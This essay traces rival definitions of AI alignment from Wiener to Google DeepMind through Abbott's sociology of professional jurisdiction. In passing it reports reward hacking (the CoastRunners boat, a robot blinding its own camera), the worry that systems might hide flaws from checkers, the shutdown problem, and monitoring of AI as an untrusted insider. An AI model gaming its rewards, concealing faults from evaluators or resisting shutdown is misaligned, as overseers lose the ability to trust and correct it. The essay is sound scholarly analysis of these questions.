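# How AI alignment was defined as a technical discipline, and which professions will oversee AI

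## Alignment, professions and Abbott's model of jurisdiction

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It is needed because engineers rarely program a modern system's behaviour line by line. Instead, they choose a measure of success, such as a score in a game or a rating from a human judge, and a training process adjusts the system until it does well on that measure. The measure usually differs slightly from what the engineers actually want.

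The standard example comes from 2016, when researchers at the AI company OpenAI described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races, but the training rewarded points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the route and not for completing the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it did what the training rewarded, scoring on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

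A boat going round in circles harms nobody, but the same gap could do harm in a system that approves loans or runs a company's software. Another worry is that more capable systems could hide the gap from the people checking them. Researchers disagree about how much of this "alignment" covers and have offered rival definitions.

Alignment is part of AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, though some people use the two terms as synonyms. AI ethics is research on the social harms of AI, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and concentrated power, and it has its own conferences and methods. AI oversight means checking how people build and use AI systems, with some power to demand changes or say no. A regulator who can block a release has that power, as does a company's safety team if its objection can stop a launch, but a professor who publishes a damning paper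 about a model does not. A hired tester's work counts as oversight only if somebody has to act on the findings.

Many groups want a say in how AI is overseen. Alignment researchers mostly come from machine learning, and many work for the companies whose systems they study. AI ethicists, lawyers, economists, philosophers, and engineers trained on aircraft or chemical plants claim much of the same work. Accountants and other auditors see a market for their services, company executives want to keep the decisions in-house, and civil servants have their own duties. Who ends up doing which part of the work is the kind of question sociologists have studied for decades in medicine, law and accountancy.

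### Start from the work

Sociologists used to hold that an occupation became a profession, like law or medicine, by founding a school, then an association, and then adding examinations, a licence and a code of ethics. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), started instead from the work that occupations do. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, Abbott (1998) told librarians, who had sought professional status for about a century, that "there is no escalator." A licence does not protect an occupation once new knowledge transforms its work or a rival takes part of the work away. American doctors had completed every step, yet by the 1990s most of them drew salaries from bureaucracies, while insurers and governments set their fees.

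The central term in his alternative is jurisdiction, the recognised link between a profession and the work it controls. Two groups can seldom both fully control the same work, so professions form a system in which each one's position depends on its neighbours. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, Abbott (1986) applied the idea to lawyers, using complaints about unqualified practice in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. He found that American lawyers competed mainly with corporations and English lawyers mainly with the state. He used this contrast to explain why the two legal professions came to look so different, which would have been hard to do with a checklist of schools and licences.

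A jurisdiction covers a set of tasks. *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* (Møller, Skovsgaard and de Vreese, 2025), which applies the model to journalism, quotes Abbott's definition of tasks as "human problems amenable to expert service". Any such problem has objective properties, which experts cannot change by redescribing them, and subjective ones, which come from how experts describe and handle the problem. For example, the effect of heavy drinking on the liver is objective. Whether the drinking is a sin, a crime or a disease is subjective, and the answer determines whether a minister, a police officer or a doctor handles the case. Technology, law, economic pressure and the organisations where people work also count as objective, because they press on a profession from outside.

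Professional work on a task then consists of three acts:

- Diagnosis: the expert gathers the facts of a case and fits them into a category that the profession recognises.
- Inference: the expert reasons from that category to a remedy, where the category alone does not dictate one.
- Treatment: the expert acts on the problem.

The medical vocabulary is a metaphor that also fits lawyers and architects. Each act can also make a profession's jurisdiction vulnerable. In Abbott's account, when a treatment's results are easy to measure, outsiders can compare providers and switch. Work that needs almost no inference looks routine, and employers eventually give it to a clerk or a machine. When work needs fresh inference every time, clients begin to suspect guesswork. The safest jurisdictions lie somewhere between these two extremes. Møller and colleagues think journalism is too close to the routine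 end, because a lot of news writing follows a formula and journalists seldom meet the readers whose needs they are supposed to diagnose.

The same scheme applies to AI. Suppose a bank's lending model turns down far more people from one district than their repayment records justify. An alignment researcher might diagnose a badly chosen training objective and change it. An AI ethicist might diagnose discrimination and ask whether the bank should be using the model at all. A lawyer might see a breach of lending rules, and a safety engineer might see a missing alarm. Whichever diagnosis the bank accepts, the profession that made it has a good chance of getting the budget for the treatment.

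### Why abstract knowledge wins work

In Abbott's model, a group needs abstract knowledge as well as practical skill to win arguments like that one, because general ideas let it redescribe a problem as one of its own. The blog essay *The professions as an object of study* quotes the key passage from his book. Beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, but neither step helps them take over a neighbouring occupation's work, because "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". His example is medicine, which took over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children by presenting each as something a doctor treats. A 2019 review of the book, *The system of professions*, notes that he defines a profession as an occupation that can abstract its knowledge enough to solve new problems and move into new areas.

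Professions can also use abstraction to defend their jurisdiction. When a rival offers a cheaper technique, the incumbents can reply that it treats a symptom and that only they understand the cause. But a theory general enough to cover every human problem does not persuade people that its owners can fix any particular one, so Abbott expects groups that claim jurisdiction over everything to hold rather little of it.

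University academics organize much of this knowledge into systems that practitioners may never use in their daily work. The knowledge still helps practitioners because it gives their methods legitimacy, is used to train newcomers and occasionally leads to a new treatment.

### Where groups make their claims, and how contests end

A profession has to make its claim to work before an audience, and Abbott distinguishes three arenas for doing so: the workplace, public opinion and the law. In a workplace, the division of tasks can shift within months, because whoever is present when something needs doing tends to do it, and assistants pick up a rough version of their superiors' knowledge. Public images of a profession take years to change. The law usually changes most slowly. Legislators and judges set exact boundaries between occupations, and those boundaries can remain law long after people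 in the workplace have stopped observing them.

The history of American lawyers offers some good evidence for that last point. Between 1937 and 1944 the American bar signed national agreements with collection agencies, insurance adjusters, trust companies, estate agents, accountants and others about who could do what. Abbott gave these agreements little attention in his study because he judged that they "really had little to do with workplace reality". The records he read showed practitioners in the other occupations ignoring the earlier state-level versions, and lawyers in Pennsylvania and New York had to keep reopening talks with the bankers.

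A later contest, between lawyers and accountants, went through all three arenas. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, traces the accountants' push, from the 1980s on, to sell legal services through firms that joined the two professions. They got furthest in continental Europe, where the legal profession was fragmented, and in Spain such firms operated for years while their legal status was unclear. In the United States, a model rule of the American Bar Association forbade lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers. In July 2000 a commission of the association recommended relaxing the rule, and the association's House of Delegates rejected the idea. The accountants' credibility collapsed after the Enron accounting scandal of late 2001 and others in 2002, and state bar authorities left the matter unresolved. The ranking of the arenas by speed is therefore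 only a tendency, because a scandal can change public opinion faster than a workplace can reorganize.

Contests end, at least for a while, in what the model calls settlements. Winning outright is only one of them.

| Settlement | What each side holds | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession controls the work and can shut others out | American lawyers and courtroom advocacy |
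| Subordination | One profession directs the work and another carries it out under its authority | Doctors and nurses in a hospital |
| Division of labour | Each side controls a separate part of a job that needs both | Architects and structural engineers on a building |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One profession controls the theory while others do much of the practice | Psychiatrists and the wider body of psychotherapists |
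| Advisory jurisdiction | One profession may comment on or soften what another decides | Hospital chaplains and doctors |
| Division by client | Both sides do similar work for different people | Private therapists for the well-off, social workers for the poor |

Some of these settlements are more stable than others. Subordination needs constant upkeep because subordinates learn the work. English solicitors relied on large numbers of managing clerks, and Abbott found signs that some of the clerks sided with the state when it began taking over legal work. An advisory role can be a profession's first step into another's work or what remains after it has lost that work, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Division by client lasts only while the stronger group has enough work for its members. After that, it can start serving all clients.

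### What starts a dispute

Settlements hold until something disturbs them, very often technology. A new machine or method creates tasks that nobody yet owns, or demystifies old ones. Abbott points out that people have long built expertise into objects. Printed legal forms have let people avoid lawyers for centuries, and calculating machines began replacing human workers in the late nineteenth century. In 1998 he doubted that this threatened the professions much, because such devices took only the dullest work and, unlike experts, could not reproduce or improve themselves. His argument is weaker for AI, which Møller and colleagues treat as a competitor to journalists in its own right, much as public relations agents were in the 1920s.

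Organisations worried Abbott more. A hospital chain or a large accounting firm can take on every level of expert work, and organisations can do jobs too large for any individual, such as designing a skyscraper. Outsiders often own these organisations, and commercial rules then compete with professional ones. The owner of an expensive database or laboratory has power over the experts who need it. Organisations can also take over training. Arthur Andersen, then a leading accounting firm, hired people straight from their first degrees and trained them as accountants at a college on a campus it had bought.

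Vacancies also start disputes. A profession that moves towards better work tends to neglect its old work, and a neighbouring profession takes that over, leaving a gap of its own. One change can pass through several occupations before one of them absorbs it. Within existing work, one group's gain is another's loss, though the losers do not always resist. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the solicitors' body in England, complained that the merchants of the City of London had deserted the High Court and were taking their disputes to arbitrators, but Abbott found little evidence of any campaign against the arbitrators. Entirely new work need not come at another group's expense, at least at first, as when industry created jobs for engineers. Disputes over new work start when more than one group claims it, which is roughly the situation in AI oversight.

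### Clergy, neurologists and psychiatrists

The book's last long case applies the whole model to personal problems in the United States, meaning the worry, exhaustion and family misery that fall well short of madness. In the middle of the nineteenth century, ministers and other professionals dealt with these problems, but no single profession had jurisdiction over them. Abbott (1980), in *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life*, found that early pastoral writers valued such troubles chiefly as aids to salvation. The minister's diagnosis concerned the soul, and relieving the parishioner's distress was secondary.

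Neurologists offered a rival diagnosis after the Civil War. George Beard popularised the name neurasthenia for an exhaustion of the nerves, which he blamed on the pace of modern life, with its steam power and telegraphs. Neurologists inferred that a patient who had run out of nervous energy needed to build it up again, so they prescribed rest, feeding and sometimes mild electric current. The theory had little support, since nobody could find the damage in the nerves, but it created a jurisdiction by turning a vague unhappiness into something a person could take to a doctor.

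Psychiatrists at this time ran mental hospitals and had little to do with people living at home. In the first twenty years of the twentieth century they began working outside the hospitals and, according to Abbott, displaced the neurologists. They had the advantage of a better abstraction, which described mental trouble as a failure of adjustment between a person and the demands of his or her life. This description fitted the asylum patient, the nervous clerk and the young offender equally well, whereas the neurologists' explanation, exhausted nerves, fitted only the clerk. The idea of adjustment also brought psychiatrists into the criminal courts, and some of them proposed replacing the criminal justice system with a mental health system. Neurologists and psychiatrists held the same medical licence, so they competed mostly in clinics and before the public rather than through the law.

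Meanwhile the clergy were short of work. Church attendance was at its lowest in American history. Ministers put their energy into social welfare and helped create the profession of social work, but social workers then rejected them as amateurs. The ministers moved on to counselling individuals, which psychiatrists were already doing. Social workers, tired of endless casework, were also moving towards counselling.

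In the terms of the table, psychiatrists won intellectual jurisdiction over everyday problems, while the clergy kept many of the people who had them. A very small profession set the terms on which much larger ones worked. The 2019 review, *The system of professions*, gives this as a case of one profession seizing another's work, a version Abbott had argued against in 1980. Psychiatry stayed minuscule until after the Second World War, so it cannot literally have taken over the nation's troubles. The theory did change, and when later pastoral writers proposed to treat everyday problems directly, they took their ideas from psychiatry. Abbott's book ends the case under the heading "The Clergy Surrender", which fits his 1980 account if the clergy surrendered the definition of the problem.

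The case also shows that the model is much easier to apply in hindsight. It can be used to identify which groups were likely to conflict and why, but not to predict which would win, because it has no formula for weighing the forces involved, a criticism made in the 2019 review.

### Boundary work

Abbott's model gives little detail about how a profession persuades people that a problem belongs to it, as psychiatrists had to do with nervous patients. The usual source on such persuasion is a study of scientists, Gieryn's (1983) *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Philosophers had long tried to find the feature that separates science from everything else; Karl Popper proposed that observation can in principle refute a scientific theory. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice, when a grant or a place in the curriculum depends on it. In what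 he calls boundary work, scientists pick out certain characteristics of science and advertise them in contrast to some rival, so as to gain authority and money, shut out competitors or keep politicians from interfering.

His main example is John Tyndall, a lecturer at the Royal Institution in London who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall's two obstacles were the church and the engineers. He described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the church. During a dispute over national days of prayer in the 1870s, he backed a proposed experiment, never carried out, in which the whole country would pray for one hospital and observers would compare its death rates before and after. The engineers were harder to argue against, because many Britons credited them, not scientists, with steam engines and telegraphs. Tyndall therefore described science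 to set it apart from engineering as theoretical, not done for money, and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*.

The two descriptions are in tension, but Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side suited the opponent he faced. His public arguments did not always work, and they counted for little against engineers who already held high office. As scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouses, he pressed for more fundamental research, but the Board followed its engineers, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

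Boundary work can also exclude people. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the phrenologists, who judged character from the bumps on a skull, had a popular reputation as scientists. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted them, their leader George Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The two men also disagreed about who was fit to judge. Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, while Hamilton challenged him to find a single practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. The city's anatomists and their allies won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and he never got his phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiologists later took over some phrenological ideas, which suggests that scientists can expel a group and still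 keep part of its knowledge.

Other researchers have since applied the term well beyond science. The review *Boundary Work among Groups, Occupations and Organizations* (2019) uses it for any purposeful effort to influence the boundaries that affect groups, occupations or organisations. This definition easily covers an argument over what counts as "real" AI safety.

### Boundaries before groups

In his 1995 essay "Things of Boundaries", Abbott argued that boundaries can come before the groups they enclose. Talk of psychiatrists pushing neurologists, or anatomists excluding phrenologists, assumes that the groups already existed and had edges to defend. In Abbott's account, small local differences first appear in many places, between ways of doing a job or between kinds of worker, and are not yet the edges of anything. A group forms only when people later link a number of these differences so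 that they enclose a space. It becomes a real social thing when it lasts and starts to have effects of its own.

Abbott's example is American social work. In the late nineteenth century, some people visited poor families for charities, and before long others supervised offenders on probation or helped patients in hospitals. Within each kind of work, distinctions were emerging between trained and untrained workers and between paid staff and volunteers. These distinctions came before the profession of social work, which formed as people connected them. Different connections would have produced a different profession or none.

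AI oversight looks more like social work in 1890 than like medicine. It has no settled profession with clear boundaries, but there are differences within the work, such as those between people who train a model and people who test it, or between testers employed by the developer and outside testers. Some of these differences may combine to form the boundary of a profession, while others may never be more than divisions within a company.

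## How researchers defined alignment as a technical problem

Between 1960 and 2025, researchers produced at least seven influential definitions of what it means for an AI system to pursue the wrong thing. Each is a diagnosis in Abbott's sense, because it determines which failures count as the problem and therefore who has the training to treat them. Under nearly all of them, a system has gone wrong when its behaviour departs from what somebody wanted, but they differ on whose wishes count.

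Researchers disagree about how to define alignment, and the definition determines whether a model that causes harm by following instructions is misaligned. For example, an employer might tell an AI model to rank women below equally qualified men. If the model does so without error, the employer gets what it asked for, but the women lose their chance of a job. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks whether harms of this kind, such as hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities, mean that AI is misaligned.

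### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. He cited checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with such a machine once it is running, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

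Wiener gave two examples. Engineers might train a machine to fight a nuclear war by having it play war games. If the scoring rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine could win on points in a war the country did not survive. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also saw speed as part of the problem, because a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. He wanted human understanding to develop in step with the machine's performance.

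Wiener offered no method for achieving this. He called the problem a moral one and compared it to slavery, in which a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, although complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. In Abbott's terms, this was a diagnosis with hardly any treatment, and it created no work for any occupation. Recognition came much later. For example, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, describes a striking overlap with the themes of that web forum, where people discuss AI risk.

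Wiener also used "we" loosely. In his factory example it means the owner, and in his war example it means the whole country. This didn't weaken his argument because in both examples the machine ruins the people who gave the order. The hiring model, however, does not harm the employer. Its purpose is right if "we" means the employer, but probably wrong if "we" means the country.

### Friendly AI and value alignment

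From 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, used the name "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he distinguished two ways of failing to build one. In a technical failure, the system does not work as its builders think it does. He retold the story, possibly a legend, of a neural network that was trained to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In a philosophical failure, the builders make what they intended, but it is the wrong thing to build, as sincere communists might have done if they had been able to program an AI with their politics.

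This diagnosis was so broad that anyone working on the problem needed both a theory of intelligence and a theory of what is good, and few people had training in both. It mostly left out ordinary software, because Yudkowsky was concerned with machines that might one day outthink people. He would have had to class the hiring model as a philosophical failure, although the model was far too weak to concern him.

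Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought the idea to mainstream AI researchers under the name "value alignment". According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he drafted an open letter in January 2015 and was the first to sign it. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and stated, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

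*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which accompanied the letter, set out a very broad research agenda. It called for forecasts of which jobs machines would take and for work on privacy, autonomous weapons and the liability of carmakers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted lawyers, economists, political scientists and ethicists involved. Within computer science, they listed four kinds of work: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against attackers, and human control after the system starts running.

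Aligning a system's values with human ones was a small item in this plan, under long-term validity. The argument for it concerned the limits of safety proofs, which have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm, because the real world may break φ or because ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and his co-authors gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers ask it to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can dump its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt forever. No proof can rule out this sort of error, because nobody has a formal statement of "desirable" to check ψ against. Writing ψ out by hand looked impractical for a powerful system acting in many fields, so they suggested that a system might learn it instead, for example by inverse reinforcement learning,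 in which a program infers a person's preferences from what that person does.

That proposal turned part of an ethical question into a problem of statistical inference, which AI researchers know how to work on. It also left them to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell conceded that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and that human values show "regional variations", but he was encouraged by the amount of evidence about human actions and attitudes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, hosts his slides for a talk on its website. They list differences between individuals and cultures among the "obvious difficulties" and end the discussion with "Moral philosophy as a major industry", which suggests that he expected philosophers to have work too.

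*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reports Russell's view that the AI field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. He did not want a separate profession for alignment. Under his approach, every AI researcher would work on it, just as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their subject and bridge engineers worry about bridges falling down.

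Under value alignment, the judgment of the hiring model depends on which human behaviour it learned from. A system that had learned the values of people in general would presumably refuse an instruction to discriminate. But the employer's past decisions are also human behaviour, and a system that learned from those would discriminate without being told to.

### A problem for logicians

On 23 December 2014, a few weeks before Russell's letter, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a narrower programme. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned" to describe "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". They divided the problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates while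 its programmers correct the mistakes they are bound to make in the first version.

The agenda explains unusually clearly how its topics were chosen. The researchers wanted problems that allowed immediate progress, bore specifically on alignment, and were being studied by few others. They considered program verification "absolutely crucial" for reliable software but left it out because a lively community already worked on it. In Abbott's terms, the group was looking for vacant work.

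Soares and Fallenstein then argued, by analogy with chess, that theory had to come first. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but without the concept nobody could explain why a practical shortcut should work. They wanted the same kind of foundation for intelligent agents. One of their problems concerns an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy must make the same move as the agent. Another, the shutdown problem, is to find preferences under which an agent switches off when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Such work required mathematical logic and decision theory but no access to a company's models, which suited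 a small non-profit.

The definition was broader than the research. "Beneficial" is one of its main words, but the authors wrote that they "largely leave the philosophical questions aside". Their work on learning values targeted the preferences of the system's operators, though a footnote allowed that the target might instead be all humans or all sapient creatures. They saw a danger in targeting operators' preferences and warned that operators with total control of a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later research agenda, notes that their agenda does not directly address systems serving several stakeholders.

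The hiring model would fail this definition even if it were smarter than any human, since its goal is not beneficial. None of the research on reliability or correction would reveal this fault, because the model pursues the goal it has and would presumably stop if the employer told it to.

### Accidents in machine learning

In 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the problem a form that people who trained neural networks could use. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents. An accident, in their definition, happens when a designer has a certain objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

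- Negative side effects: the objective leaves something out, so the robot knocks over a vase because that way is faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the designers know what they want but cannot check it often enough. The robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, and it can't ask about every object.
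- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems come from a wrong objective, the third from an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate, and the last two from the learning process. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners is a case of reward hacking.

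Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is boundary work of the kind Gieryn found in Tyndall's lectures. Like Tyndall, Amodei and colleagues distinguished their work from two other kinds. The first was the work of people who worried about superintelligence. The paper says that extreme scenarios can lead to speculative discussions lacking precision. It credits MIRI with studying some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and describes its own focus as the empirical study of practical problems in modern machine learning. The second was research on AI's effects on society. Near its end, the paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that it does not take up, though it says research on them has "both urgency and great promise". These distinctions let machine learning researchers work on safety with familiar tools and without taking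 a position on either superintelligence or discrimination.

Some later researchers went beyond this boundary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list with a 2022 survey in which Dan Hendrycks and others added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting to the field.

The hiring model's behavior is not an accident under the 2016 paper's definition, because its designer had an objective in mind and got the expected result. The women's complaint concerns fairness, which the paper left to others.

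### Trying to do what the operator wants

Two years later, Paul Christiano, another of the six, again changed what counted as alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition covers the assistant's motives but not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to please H. Teaching A more about H would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned. An aligned assistant can also misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or make a moral error.

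The alignment problem therefore excludes making an AI competent and working out what is good. Christiano left these problems out because he thought they were much less urgent and expected them to need completely different techniques. The second reason is close to an argument for a division of labour, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel later drew a similar line between technical and normative questions. Christiano had earlier spoken of "the control problem", which covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box. He now used "alignment" to mean avoiding that difference in the first place, which excluded containment.

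He called the definition "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what "trying" means for a machine, and the obvious answer, that a system tries to do whatever its training rewarded, looks wrong. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it does not follow that they are trying to reproduce. He found "what H wants" even harder to define. He wanted the problem to have a name, but did not much mind whether that name was "alignment".

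Christiano's definition still spread. In December 2018, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted meaning of "AI alignment" in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, but noted that Christiano's had gained a decent amount of traction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, uses a closely related definition, asking how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". By the time of a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was calling his version "intent alignment", which leaves "alignment" free for broader uses.

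The hiring model is fully aligned with its operator because it ranks women lower, as the employer wants. Under Christiano's definition, any fault lies with H, the employer, so there is no alignment problem for researchers to fix.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

A large company's safety researchers have to decide which risks to spend effort on, and their definitions reflect this. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that at least matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs:

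- Misuse: a user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that it didn't know needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

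The second definition uses "knowingly" in a specific sense. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if it is present in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if the system cannot put it into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody had told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

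On this reading, misalignment includes some problems that Amodei and colleagues had left to others. The first example Shah and colleagues give is a decision system that rejects too many loan applicants from minority groups because some part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated this kind of bias as a fairness problem outside their scope. The 2025 paper counts it as misalignment by definition, so an alignment researcher can claim to work on it. In practice, however, the paper covers only harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, which a biased loan system would hardly cause.

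The DeepMind plan also sets aside two of its four areas of risk, mistakes and structural risks. DeepMind's researchers expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to deal with mistakes. Structural risks often call for political discussion and for new norms and institutions, which a developer can't supply alone. That left misuse and misalignment to DeepMind's own researchers and to security engineers, whose role had grown since Christiano's essay. The plan also includes a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model. It treats the AI as an untrusted insider and limits it with monitoring and access controls. This brings back containment as a safety measure, though not as part of the definition of alignment.

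How the hiring model's case is classified now depends on the company that built the model. If that company forbids discrimination, the employer is misusing its product. The model may also be misaligned, since it knowingly does harm its developer did not intend, and Shah and colleagues accept that the areas overlap. If the developer approves of the instruction, or the employer built the model itself, the harm does not go against the developer's intent, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. The model made no mistake, and the harm is not structural because somebody intended it, so the case fits none of the four areas. Shah and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, but harm that a developer intends is a fairly large omission.

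| Definition | Whose wishes count | What it leaves out | Who can work on it | The hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | "We": an owner or a country | Little | Nobody in particular | Depends on who "we" are |
| Yudkowsky, from 2001 | Humanity | Ordinary software | Theorists of both intelligence and ethics | A philosophical failure, but too weak to matter |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | People in general | Little | AI researchers, with lawyers, economists and ethicists | Misaligned, unless it learns its values from the employer |
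| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Humanity in the definition, operators in much of the research | Most ethical questions, and topics others already study | Logicians and decision theorists | Not aligned, but the research would miss it |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | The designer | Privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency, policy | Machine learning researchers | No accident |
| Christiano, 2018 | The operator | Competence, containment, knowing what is good | Researchers who can shape a system's motives | Aligned |
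| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | The developer | Mistakes, structural risks, anything short of severe harm | Developers' researchers and security engineers | Misuse if the developer objects, otherwise nothing |

### What the narrow definitions buy

The table shows an uneven drift from humanity's wishes towards those of whoever builds or runs the system. The main reason for accepting the narrower definitions is that researchers can make progress on them. For example, to stop the cleaning robot from knocking over the vase, Amodei and colleagues first consider penalising it by the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state and its initial state. This fails because the robot would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But if the robot is holding a heavy box, doing nothing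 could mean dropping it, so the next version compares the robot with a policy already known to be safe. Each version has a specific flaw that researchers can fix. Work on what a good society would want from its robots has not so far progressed in this way.

Shah and colleagues point out that misalignment, as they define it, is a property of the AI system itself, so an assessor can evaluate it for a given set of inputs by examining only the model. To assess misuse, mistakes and structural risks, an assessor also has to study where and how people use the system. The definition is therefore also convenient for alignment researchers, who can make the diagnosis in the laboratory, and even more convenient for a company that controls access to the model.

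In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) interpret this as a claim to authority. They compared AI safety with research on fair machine learning and on robots that work alongside people, and argued that each field gains legitimacy by presenting a social problem as technically tractable. They ranked AI safety as the most general of the three. In Abbott's model such abstraction is a strength, as in the case of the biased loan system. But fairness researchers had their own formal criteria and conference by then, so tractability alone does not explain which group gains control of a problem.

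### What they take for granted

The narrow definitions depend on an assumption about whose intent counts. For much of the work, this assumption is harmless. Nobody wants a cleaning robot to put a wet mop in a socket, so it doesn't matter whether the robot is judged by the intent of its designer, its operator or humanity. The definitions differ in practice only when the person giving the orders and the people affected want different things, as with the employer and the women. AI ethicists have objected to this assumption at length.

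It also arises in the literature on catastrophic risk. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) take the danger of misaligned AGI seriously, but argue that aligned AGI is also a substantial danger because people could use it to do catastrophic harm. They argue that some approaches to alignment would in principle not add to this danger, but that many current techniques plausibly do. The hiring model shows the same tradeoff on a smaller scale, since it discriminates more thoroughly the better it follows instructions.

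Judging failures against the designer's intent can also misdirect an investigation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applied the 2016 categories to real failures, including the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, which looks like a typical machine learning accident. But the car's safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could check on their drivers but rarely did. The official investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. One crash can't show that the 2016 categories are wrong, and Amodei and colleagues never said that their list was complete, but it does show that a correct technical diagnosis may miss the part of the problem that most needed fixing.

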